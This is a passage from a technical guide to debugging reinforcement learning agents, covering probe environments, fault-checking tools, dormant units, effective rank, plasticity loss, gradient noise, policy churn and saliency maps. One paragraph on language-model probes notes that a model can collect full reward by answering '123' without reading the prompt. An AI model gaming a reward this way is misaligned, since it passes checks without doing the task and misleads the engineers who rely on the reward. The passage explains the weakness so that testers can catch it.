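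Probe environments test the whole training loop on tasks so small that the engineer knows the right answer in advance. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide from the algorithm library AgileRL, provides five of them, each adding one component to the one before. When an agent fails a probe after passing the earlier ones, the likely cause is the component that probe added.

The first probe has one observation, one action and a constant reward of 1, and the episode ends after a single step. AgileRL's *Probe Environments* includes the correct value, 1.0, in its code. The agent has no choice to make and the observation carries no information, so AgileRL attributes a failure to the value network's loss. The size of the error can narrow down the cause further. An estimate that doesn't move suggests the updates never reach the network, whereas one that climbs far above 1 suggests a missing terminal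 state, because the program keeps adding the value of a next step that doesn't exist.

In the second probe, the reward depends on the observation, for example +1 for one picture and −1 for another. If a program passes the first probe but predicts 0 for both pictures, its value network is not using the observation. The program may be feeding the network a blank array, or pairing rewards with the wrong observations.

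The third probe delays the reward. Suppose an episode has two steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first state has a value of 0.99 and the second has a value of 1. An estimate of 1 for the first state means the program does not discount, and an estimate of 0 means it does not pass value back from later steps.

The fourth probe introduces a choice of actions. The observation is always the same, and the reward depends on the action. According to AgileRL, if the value network has passed the earlier probes, a failure here suggests a fault in the policy's loss or updates. For instance, a sign error in the policy loss would make the agent learn to prefer the worse action.

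In the fifth probe, the best action depends on the observation, so the value and policy networks have to work together. AgileRL lists more possible causes of failure here: the algorithm as a whole, how the program builds its batches, or the settings. A program that shuffles observations separately from actions and advantages can fail this probe even if it passes the fourth, where all observations are identical.

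AgileRL's DQN example allows 1,000 learning steps for each probe except the delayed-reward probe, which gets 3,000. These tasks are so easy that a failure is unlikely to be bad luck, but that isn't true of larger toy problems. PyTorch's checklist recommends small tasks with known best returns, such as Mountain Car, but a sound algorithm can fail on Mountain Car with some seeds, as happened in the runs described in the previous section.

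A program can pass all five probes and still contain bugs. An agent that never explores can pass the fourth if the wrong action brings a reward of −1, because it tries that action, lowers its estimate of the action's value and switches to the other. The probes also replace the engineer's own environment, so they cannot reveal a bug in the maze simulator. The five probes don't test memory either, but an engineer with a recurrent agent can add one that shows a signal on the first step and rewards the matching action on the second, which an agent without memory could only guess.

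*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues) provides fast toy environments for the next stage of debugging. An engineer can vary the reward delay, the randomness or the number of irrelevant features one at a time to see which makes the agent fail.

### Probes for language models

AgileRL also has four probes for language models, in which observations and actions are text. In the first, the prompt is fixed and the model must produce a fixed digit. In the second, the prompt is a digit d from 1 to 3 and the correct answer is (d mod 3) + 1, so the answers for 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 3 and 1. The third applies the same rule to the sum of two digits. Each of these three tasks lasts one turn and gives a reward of +1 or −1.

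In the fourth probe, the model has five turns to reach a target by moving left or right along a row of four positions. The reward is −0.1 for each intermediate step, 1 for reaching the target, and −1 for running out of turns. The model sees the target only in the first observation and must remember it from then on, according to AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments*. A program that drops earlier turns from the model's input would pass the other three probes but fail this one.

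A model can earn the full reward on the first three probes without reading the prompt. These probes give a reward of +1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the model's answer, and in the default set-up that digit is always 1, 2 or 3, so answering "123" every time always works. Some of AgileRL's test scripts also measure exact matches, which would expose this, so an engineer should watch that number as well as the reward.

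### Checking the source code

An automatic checker can look for known faults without probes, either by reading the program or by monitoring its training. Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter, which reads the source code and turns it into a graph whose nodes stand for parts such as "initialise the environment", "step" and "exploration". Each fault type has a rule that describes a missing or misplaced part. For example, if no step follows the initialisation, DRLinter reports that the program never advances the environment.

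DRLinter found the faults in all 15 programs into which its developers had inserted bugs. On six real programs from Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the known faults and raised no false alarms. A check took 1.7 seconds on average. But the real programs came from the same collection as the taxonomy that the rules are based on, so the test does not show how well the rules work on new code. This version handles only DQN programs written with two particular libraries. Its graph leaves out the details of the neural network, so it missed a faulty activation function in one of the six real programs.

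### Monitoring training with RLExplorer

RLExplorer, by Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors a program during training and prints warnings with likely causes. It keeps the checks on weights, biases, gradients, activations, loss and fit from an earlier tool for supervised networks, and drops those on accuracy and labels. The checks it keeps mostly concern the network's numerical health, which the next section covers. It also adds 24 checks on eight parts of the learning loop.

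| Part | Example of a condition that triggers a warning |
|---|---|
| Actions | More than 10 identical actions in an episode |
| Agent | KL divergence of 0.1 or more between successive updates, on a fixed batch |
| Environment | Random actions easily reach the maximum reward |
| Exploration rate | The rate changes too abruptly |
| Reward | The return is stuck at a low level in the last 20% of episodes |
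| Episode length | Episodes hit the step limit while the average reward is still low |
| States | Observations outside the range −10 to 10 |
| Value targets | The program's targets differ from those RLExplorer computes |

The last check resembles a supervised test, because the correct answer follows from a formula. Most of the others rely on limits that Bouchoucha and colleagues chose through trial and error, discussion with experts, or earlier work, including an essay on debugging by Andy Jones that AgileRL's guide also recommends. Users can change the limits and will often need to. For example, a robot that correctly drives 15 steps down a straight corridor exceeds the limit on identical actions. Another check measures how much the network's outputs vary when parts of the network are switched off at random, and warns if the standard deviation exceeds 0.5. That is a very large variation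 for the maze robot, whose values lie between 0 and 1, but a negligible one for a CartPole agent with values near 60.

To test RLExplorer on real faults, Bouchoucha and colleagues searched 426 Stack Overflow posts and found 11 with code they could reproduce, containing 12 faults. RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of them. It slowed training by 3% to 25%, with an average of 16%.

Twelve faults are too few for a precise detection rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 98%. The sample is also narrow, since nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole and ten used DQN or a variant of it. The only program that used a policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO, contained one of the two faults RLExplorer missed, a wrong calculation of the discounted reward. RLExplorer's list of faults comes from a study by Nikanjam and colleagues, which also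 includes six of the posts among its examples.

RLExplorer's false alarm rate on healthy programs is unknown because all 11 programs in the test had a fault. The tool occasionally warned of faults that the posts did not mention, and Bouchoucha and colleagues judged by hand that these warnings were related to the main fault. With 24 checks, the false alarm rate could easily be high. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm on a healthy run, and the checks were independent, 71% of healthy runs would produce at least one warning.

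In a second test, 15 people with up to five years' experience looked for five faults in a small DQN program. They spent 15 minutes without RLExplorer and then 10 minutes with it. Six people found nothing by hand. On average, the group diagnosed 0.87 faults by hand and 3.13 with the tool.

This comparison favours RLExplorer in several ways. Everyone worked by hand first, so they already knew the program when they started using the tool, and no group got another 10 minutes without it. Bouchoucha and colleagues had also marked where the faults were, so participants didn't have to search for them, which takes up much of real debugging. And RLExplorer has checks for the kinds of faults used, such as a target network that never updates. The study is good evidence that RLExplorer's warnings help people recognise these five faults, but it does not show that people would find 3.6 times as many in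 their own programs.

Fault checkers for supervised networks have a similar weakness. According to *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), tools that learn to recognise faults from training records often have strong reported results on the programs they learned from, but researchers rarely test them on entirely new programs.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool inserts a known fault into a working program and then runs the tests. In ordinary software, one failed test is enough to expose the fault. A reinforcement learning agent may fail by chance, so Thomas and colleagues trained ten agents with each fault and ten without it, in pairs that shared a seed, and looked for statistically significant differences in their success rates.

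μPRL, a tool from the paper of the same name, can insert eight kinds of fault, such as a wrong discount factor or too little training. The paper compares an easy set of test episodes, which the original agents had handled most comfortably, with a hard set chosen to make faulty agents fail. For PPO on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the easy episodes exposed the fault in 8% of pairs on average and the hard ones in 73%. So a faulty training program can produce an agent that looks fine when tested from easy starting positions.

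CartPole was a poor test for PPO. Even on the episodes used in training, only 10% of the faulty versions performed detectably worse than the originals. An engineer who only checked that her PPO program solves CartPole would miss most of these faults. The delayed-reward probe would reveal a wrong discount factor because it compares the value estimate with a known number and does not depend on whether the agent succeeds.

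μPRL does not locate bugs, and seven of the 15 faults its designers proposed are not built in, because they need separate code for each environment or do not apply everywhere. Making the reward sparse is one of these.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) examines the use of language models to find and repair faults in deep learning programs in general. In a reinforcement learning program, a repair that looks correct may leave the agent as weak as before or introduce a new silent fault, so an engineer should rerun the probes after accepting it.

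## Gradients, activations and inactive units when the data keep changing

An agent can stop improving even when its program passes every check described so far. The fault may then be in the network, and engineers usually look for it in the gradients and activations. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and the gradient norm is its length. An activation is the output of one unit for one input.

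In supervised training, the gradient norm usually falls as the network fits its labels. A norm near zero while the loss is still high suggests that the error signal isn't reaching the weights, and a norm that keeps growing suggests that the learning rate is too high. Activation statistics, such as each layer's mean and spread, show whether signals shrink or grow too much as they pass through the network.

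Counting dead units shows how much of the network is unused. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is dead if this sum is negative for every input to the network. It then always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't adjust its weights.

Checks for infinite gradients and other numerical faults, like those in RLExplorer, also work for reinforcement learning agents, but trends over time are harder to interpret than in supervised learning. If the number of inactive units in a classifier rises from 5 to 25 between two passes through the same photographs, the network must have changed. For a robot learning to escape a maze, batches may come from different parts of the maze, so the number of inactive units can rise even if the network stays the same. Gradient norms also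 depend on the targets, so they jump along with the value loss when the robot first finds the exit.

### Dormant units

Some units are nearly silent without being dead. To count these too, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each unit a score relative to its layer:

s_i = E|h_i(x)| / ( (1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)| )

Here h_i(x) is the output of unit i for input x, H is the number of units in the layer, and E is the average over a set of inputs. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but with this formula they average 1. A threshold of 0.1 therefore selects units whose activity is at most a tenth of the layer's average.

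A unit's score is relative to its layer's average, so a unit can become dormant even if its own output doesn't change. Suppose four units have average outputs of 2, 1, 0.97 and 0.03. The layer's average is 1, and only the last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1. If the first unit's average output rises to 40, the layer's average becomes 10.5, and the second and third units also become dormant, with scores of about 0.095 and 0.092. A threshold of zero avoids this problem because it counts only units that output zero on every input.

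Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN rose steadily during training. To find out why, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The share fell when the labels stayed fixed but rose when they reshuffled the labels during training, with a sharp increase at each reshuffle. They then trained agents offline, on a fixed log of experience. Dormant units still accumulated, but their number fell when the agents learned fixed random targets instead. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs, and an offline agent can have this problem even though its data never change.

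Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's performance. Sokar and colleagues also proposed a repair, ReDo, which regularly gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed when the agent made more updates per step of experience, and ReDo prevented the collapse.

### Effective rank

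All units in a layer can be active and still carry much the same information. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank of the last hidden layer. They put the layer's outputs for a batch into a matrix Φ, with one row per state and action and one column per unit. The singular values of this matrix, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how far the rows extend in each of d independent directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up nearly all of the total:

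srank_δ(Φ) = min { k : (σ_1 + … + σ_k) / (σ_1 + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ }

Kumar and colleagues set δ to 0.01. If the singular values are 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 3.

In agents trained offline on Atari games, the effective rank often ended between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 units. More updates on the same data lowered the rank further, and performance generally fell with it. The rank did not collapse when the networks learned from measured returns, so Kumar and colleagues attributed the collapse to targets that contain the network's own estimates. In supervised learning, a falling rank often accompanies good generalisation, so it is not always a fault.

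Kumar and colleagues computed the effective rank on random batches of the current training data. In offline training these batches always come from the same dataset, but in online training they come from a replay buffer whose contents change. A robot that has learned the shortest route fills its buffer with similar images, which can lower the effective rank even if the network stays the same.

### Separating a change in the data from a change in the network

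Suppose one unit in the robot's network responds to red doors. Last week the robot wandered through the whole maze and saw many. This week it goes straight to the exit along a corridor without red doors, so the unit outputs zero for every recent picture and counts as dormant.

To find out whether the network has lost this unit, the engineer needs a fixed reference batch, such as 2,000 observations saved last week. She passes this batch and a batch of current data through the current network and compares the results.

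| Unit's output on the reference batch | Unit's output on current data | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | The unit is in use |
| Active | Silent | The data changed, and the unit still responds to red doors |
| Silent | Silent | The network changed, because the unit was active on this batch last week |
| Silent | Active | The network changed, and the unit now responds to something else |

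The same method works for counts. Let m(θ, D) be the number of dormant units in a network with weights θ on data D, with subscript 0 for last week and 1 for today. Then

m(θ_1, D_1) − m(θ_0, D_0) = [m(θ_1, D_0) − m(θ_0, D_0)] + [m(θ_1, D_1) − m(θ_1, D_0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on the old data, and the second is the effect of the new data on the new network. Suppose the count of dormant units has risen from 5 to 25, and today's network has 8 on the reference batch. The change in the network then accounts for 3 of the 20 added units, and the change in the data accounts for the other 17. If the engineer kept last week's weights, she can also run the old network on today's data. A count near 22 would confirm that most of the rise came from the data.

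A unit that is inactive because of the current data may eventually stop responding to red doors, since it receives no gradient from the current pictures while the layers below it keep changing. DQN's replay buffer delays this because it still contains older pictures, which PPO's rollout buffer does not. Repeating the test on the reference batch shows when the unit stops responding.

A reference batch has no observations from places the robot reaches later, so the engineer should save more batches during training and keep the old ones. For a recurrent agent, she needs whole sequences, because each version of the network has to rebuild its memory from the start of the sequence. To compare gradient norms, she also has to freeze the targets.

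Inputs can also determine which units die. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose first three layers had fixed random weights. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, constant background, so the inputs to the fourth layer were all similar and far from zero. A unit with random weights then tends to be on for every screen or off for every screen. Only 3 to 6 of the fourth layer's 64 units stayed alive. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, keeping the game and the random layers the same, 59 to 63 stayed alive.

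The agents given the adjusted Pong screens also learned faster. They reached a training score of 18, out of a maximum of 21, within 5 million steps, while the others did not reach it in 50 million. In Breakout, however, the subtraction kept more units alive without clearly raising scores. In Norton's earlier work, Pong agents with only 3 to 8 live units had reached expert play after much longer training. These results come from small networks and three games, mostly with one run per setting, but they show that having few live units doesn't by itself mean an agent has failed.

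### Loss of plasticity

Researchers often treat dormant units and low rank as signs that a network is losing plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. An agent needs this ability because its targets change throughout training, whereas a classifier with fixed labels has little need of it.

In an extreme example from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps. They trained the agent normally after that, but it had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

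In a second experiment, with a more realistic nine updates per step, the agent also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to an agent with new random weights, and the new agent learned quickly. The data had been good enough, but the old networks had been unable to use them. Engineers can run the same test on their own agents. If a fresh network also fails on the old buffer, there is reason to suspect the data, the algorithm or the task.

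As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. On the Atari 100k benchmark, this raised the interquartile mean score of the algorithm SPR from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated control tasks it raised SAC's score from 501 to 656, although the 95% intervals overlapped.

To measure plasticity directly, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, paused training every 5,000 steps and trained a copy of the network on a new task for 2,000 steps. The targets of this task were

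g(x) = a + sin(10⁵ f(x))

where f is a network with random weights and a is the trained network's average prediction. The large factor makes the targets effectively random, even for similar inputs. Plasticity is then

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where θ* stands for the copy's weights after the 2,000 steps, ℓ is its remaining loss, and b is a baseline such as the variance of the targets. Lyle and colleagues averaged over ten random functions. If P is lower than it was at the start of training, the network has lost plasticity.

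The random-target test carries over well from supervised learning because the engineer sets the targets and so knows the right answers. But a network that struggles with random targets may still be able to learn the ones its task requires.

Lyle and colleagues used the test to check four suspected causes of plasticity loss: dead units, low feature rank, large weights and low rank of the weight matrices. They trained 128 DQN agents on tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Each measure correlated only weakly with plasticity, and the sign of the correlation depended on the task. For example, larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 and slightly less on MNIST. Plasticity loss often occurred without saturated units, too. None of the four can therefore explain plasticity loss in general.

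Lyle and colleagues suspected instead that the loss surface becomes more sharply curved during training, making it harder for gradient steps to reduce the loss on a new task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, reduced plasticity loss in their small tasks. It also improved Double DQN across 57 Atari games, though they did not claim that it did so by preserving plasticity.

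### Whether the measures predict failure

Later studies confirm that units go dormant in many agents but differ on how useful it is to count them. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports rising dormant shares and collapsing gradient norms in large networks, whose performance improved after resets. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) found that resetting dormant units failed to restore learning in a more modern agent that learns from images, and proposes using gradients to choose which units to reset. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), which studies teams of agents, also found that repairs worked better when units were chosen by a criterion other than dormancy.

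The relation between dormancy and weight size is also inconsistent. Many papers report that weights grow as plasticity declines. But when *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) trained image classifiers on classes that arrived in stages, the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights. Dormant units receive no gradient to counteract weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so their weights shrink.

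Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested how well measurements up to step 15,000 predicted which runs would later explode. They trained SAC agents with very wide networks and four updates per step, and stopped any run whose value loss or value estimates exploded. By step 80,000, this had happened in 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant. The table gives each measure's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a run that later exploded above one that did not (0.5 for guessing).

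| Measure | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in effective rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The share of dormant units did not predict explosions. Its scores below 0.5 don't mean that dormancy protects a run, because leaving out one run at a time pushes an uninformative measure's score below 0.5. Effective rank predicted explosions, but it fell at about the same time as the value estimates grew. The value estimates are easier to monitor because the training program already computes them.

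On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the units were dormant, but no run exploded. Even with 16 updates per step, returns kept rising up to step 60,000. Dormancy may still have hurt performance, since agents with regular resets ended with higher returns on all six seeds Bu and colleagues compared.

An exploding value network also does not reliably indicate a poor agent. On Walker2d, the runs that exploded had a median best return of 486, against 424 for the others. When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation, none of 32 runs exploded and almost no units were dormant. But where neither version exploded, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without, so an engineer who chose the version with fewer dormant units would have chosen the worse one. The explosions occurred only in very wide networks without normalisation, and there were none in 24 shorter runs with networks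 and batches of the usual size.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes plasticity loss, which tends to lower performance gradually, from unstable value learning, which is catastrophic. It found that plasticity loss was greatest very early in training and was worse when observations were noisy. Measurements that begin only after the return curve has flattened may therefore miss the decline.

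The evidence supports treating dormant units and effective rank as reasons to investigate, but showing that the network is at fault requires a direct test, such as checking whether it can fit new targets or training a fresh network on the old buffer.

### How noisy policy gradients are

A network that can still learn also needs a useful gradient. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate theirs from a limited number of steps. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked these estimates for PPO and TRPO on simulated robot tasks. At several points in training, they froze the policy and collected up to ten million steps to approximate the true gradient. They then measured the cosine similarity between this approximation and estimates from smaller samples. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and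 −1 for opposite ones.

Gradient estimates from about 2,000 steps, the usual amount per update, agreed poorly with the true gradient. The similarity was sometimes zero or negative, and it was lower on harder tasks and later in training. The agents still kept improving.

Estimates that are right on average can still have a low similarity to the true gradient. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) explains that they usually will if their variance is high. Suppose the noise in an estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient and roughly perpendicular to it. The similarity is then 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.1. Averaging 100 independent estimates reduces the noise to the length of the true gradient and raises the similarity to about 0.71. Many small updates can also average out the noise, as long as the true gradient changes slowly.

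In this example, noise accounts for almost all of the estimated gradient's norm. The norm would hardly change if the true gradient fell to zero, so a steady norm does not show that the agent is still learning.

Supervised learning also uses noisy gradients, but an engineer can compute the exact training gradient with one pass through the dataset. For an agent, she has to freeze the policy and collect more rollouts to estimate it, which may be too slow on a physical robot. Comparing gradients from two independent batches is a quicker check. If their noise is independent, the similarity between them is roughly the square of each one's similarity to the true gradient, or 0.01 in the example above.

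Part of the noise in the gradient estimates comes from errors in the value function. On Walker2d, the value networks fitted their training targets well but were about 50% off from the true returns. When Ilyas and colleagues replaced them with a value function fitted to five million steps from the current policy, the gradient estimates became much less noisy.

Agents with better gradient estimates do not always perform better. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) repeated the test with ten million samples on tasks with different kinds of actions. On Reacher, where a simulated arm must touch a target, the set-ups that performed better had worse gradient estimates.

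### Policy churn

Even a single update can change an agent's behaviour in many states that were not in the batch. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the difference between the policies before and after an update, π and π′, in each state:

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value estimate, W is 1 if the preferred action changes and 0 otherwise. The average of W over many states is the policy churn, the share of states in which the preferred action has changed.

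On Atari games, a single update of Double DQN changed the preferred action in about 9% of states, although each update used only 32 recorded steps. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At a rate of 10% per update, each state's preferred action would change about a million times on average over ten million updates. By contrast, an MNIST digit classifier changed its label for the average image about ten times during training.

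Churn continued at about 5% per update late in training, even after scores had stopped changing. It also persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data or trained on measured returns, so neither changing data nor changing targets can be the main cause. It dropped sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear function on top. Churn was also lower where the gap between the two highest action-value estimates was larger, since a small error is then less likely to reverse their order.

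High churn can be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, Double DQN learned well without random actions after the first 2% of training. When Schaul and colleagues also reduced churn by using an older copy of the network to choose actions, performance collapsed in most games.

Churn is easy to measure correctly while the data are changing, because both versions of the network receive the same states. An engineer can save the robot's network before and after an update and compare the actions the two versions prefer on the reference batch. If the robot turns left at a junction with one version and right with the next, an explanation of the left turn applies to only one moment in training. She should therefore check that neighbouring versions make the same choice before explaining it.

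## Saliency maps: which parts of the input affect an action

A classifier's saliency map is bright on the parts of the input that strongly affect the output. If the map for a photograph of a cat is bright on the sofa instead of, say, the cat's ears, the engineer will suspect that the network has learned to recognise furniture. She knows what the bright parts ought to show because the photograph is the network's entire input and the output has a name, "cat".

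To make a saliency map for a maze robot, a researcher first has to choose which output to explain, such as the probability of turning left or the value estimate. The output "left" doesn't refer to anything in the image, so a bright region on the map can have many explanations.

### Gradient, perturbation and object saliency

Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative of the output f with respect to each pixel, |∂f/∂x_i|. Computing the whole map takes only one backward pass through the network. But derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, and changing a frame in the direction of the gradient usually produces an image unlike any real frame.

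Perturbation saliency alters one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much the output changes. Object saliency does the same with whole objects, for example by painting over an enemy with the background colour. Iyer and colleagues (2018) scored each object by Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a), where s′ is the altered picture.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a perturbation method for agents that blurs a small region around a point (i, j):

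I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is highest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. If a pixel has a brightness of 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy, and the mask there is 0.5, its new brightness is 0.6. The saliency of the point for the policy is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where z stands for the logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. For the value estimate, the score is ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues computed these scores at every fifth pixel in each direction.

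Suppose the robot's logits for forward, left and right are 0, 2 and 0, which gives left a probability of 79%. Blurring a sign on the wall lowers the logit for left to 1. The probability of left falls to 58%, and the sign's saliency is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Blurring a patch of floor raises all three logits by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits. But the floor's saliency is ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, so the map is three times as bright there as on the sign. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

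### The planted-hint test

The best early evidence for the method comes from a test in which the researchers knew which pixels should matter. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, encoding the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to take. One set of agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames, while a control set learned from frames with random hints. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the team could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. But their saliency maps differed clearly, and the maps for agents trained with informative hints were bright on the hint pixels.

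Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each set playing Breakout. The share of students who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35% after the plain videos to 58% after the same videos with saliency maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain may come from watching a second time.

The hint test is close to supervised learning because the agents had a correct action for every frame and the hint was always visible in the current frame. The test shows that a saliency map can locate an input that reveals the correct action, provided that input is in the frame.

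The maps also helped with debugging. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of partly trained agents were dark over the ghosts they needed to avoid, so Greydanus and colleagues examined the reward and found that it did not penalize the agent when a ghost caught it.

### From a bright region to an explanation

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce along the top and clear many bricks. Concluding that an agent has learned to aim at tunnels because the tunnel is bright on the saliency map requires four assumptions.

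| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The map depends on what the network has learned | The method mostly traces edges in the picture |
| Altering the pixels has the same effect as removing the object | The altered picture is unlike anything in the training data |
| The region matters because of the concept the viewer has in mind | The network responds to its position or colour |
| The concept leads to the behaviour | The agent would do the same without it |

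The first two can also fail for classifiers. The others are harder to justify for agents, because "aiming" describes many actions over time, and no single network output represents it.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents, making 46 claims between them. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims had support from further experiments. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

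To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in the form "X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B". They tested three such claims on two games, using agents without memory, and computed gradient, perturbation and object saliency for each test. They ran the games in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The game itself draws the altered scene, which avoids unnatural images.

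The first claim was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the salient region should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks, but the original pattern did not return. Saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which rules out a general response to tunnels. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in its usual place, but this test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

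The second claim concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, and made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 steps.

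All four changes to the score altered the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its level in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one correlation was statistically significant. Early deaths should have raised these correlations, because Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero after a death. The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing only the score affected the agent's play. But the brightness of the score on the map did not show how the agent used it or which changes would harm its play most.

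The third claim, which had seemed obvious from watching the game, was that enemies became more salient as they approached because the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency over 1,000 frames and concluded that the two were unrelated. That is slightly too strong, because one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, so it did tend to be more salient when close. (The paper also gives −0.298 for another enemy, but this is probably a misprint, since the p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03.) When they moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves, this had almost no effect on saliency, and no correlation was stronger than −0.063.

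Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and should not serve as explanations on their own. They tested two games and one kind of agent, which is enough to show that plausible claims based on saliency maps can be false, but not how often they are. Few researchers had tested their claims. The section on changing the environment describes further tests of this kind.

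### Choosing the output to explain

One reply to such criticism is that the maps measured the wrong thing. In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues argue that a map should show what specifically affects the chosen action. In chess, removing a player's queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so older methods mark the queen as salient even when it has nothing to do with the chosen move.

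Their method, SARFA, converts the action values into shares P(s, a) with the softmax function, which also converts logits into probabilities. It then computes

Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

D is the KL divergence between the shares of the other actions before and after the change. The score is high only if the change lowers the chosen action's share and keeps the other actions' shares in about the same proportions. If the robot's numbers from the earlier example are action values, blurring the floor gives Δp = 0 and a saliency of 0, while blurring the sign gives Δp = 0.21, K = 1 and a saliency of 0.35.

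SARFA's maps also depend on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the better action gets a share of 60%. If all rewards were ten times as large, the values would rise to 8 and 4 and the share to 98%, but an agent that always takes the best action would behave the same way.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players, with or without a saliency map for the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method, and 25% with maps made by Iyer's. (The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures.) A poor map can evidently be worse than no map. But the study measured whether maps help people find good moves, and a map could do that without showing what the program's choice depended on.

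*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested how faithfully saliency maps reflect an agent's network, without using human judges. It compared five methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 states from each game.

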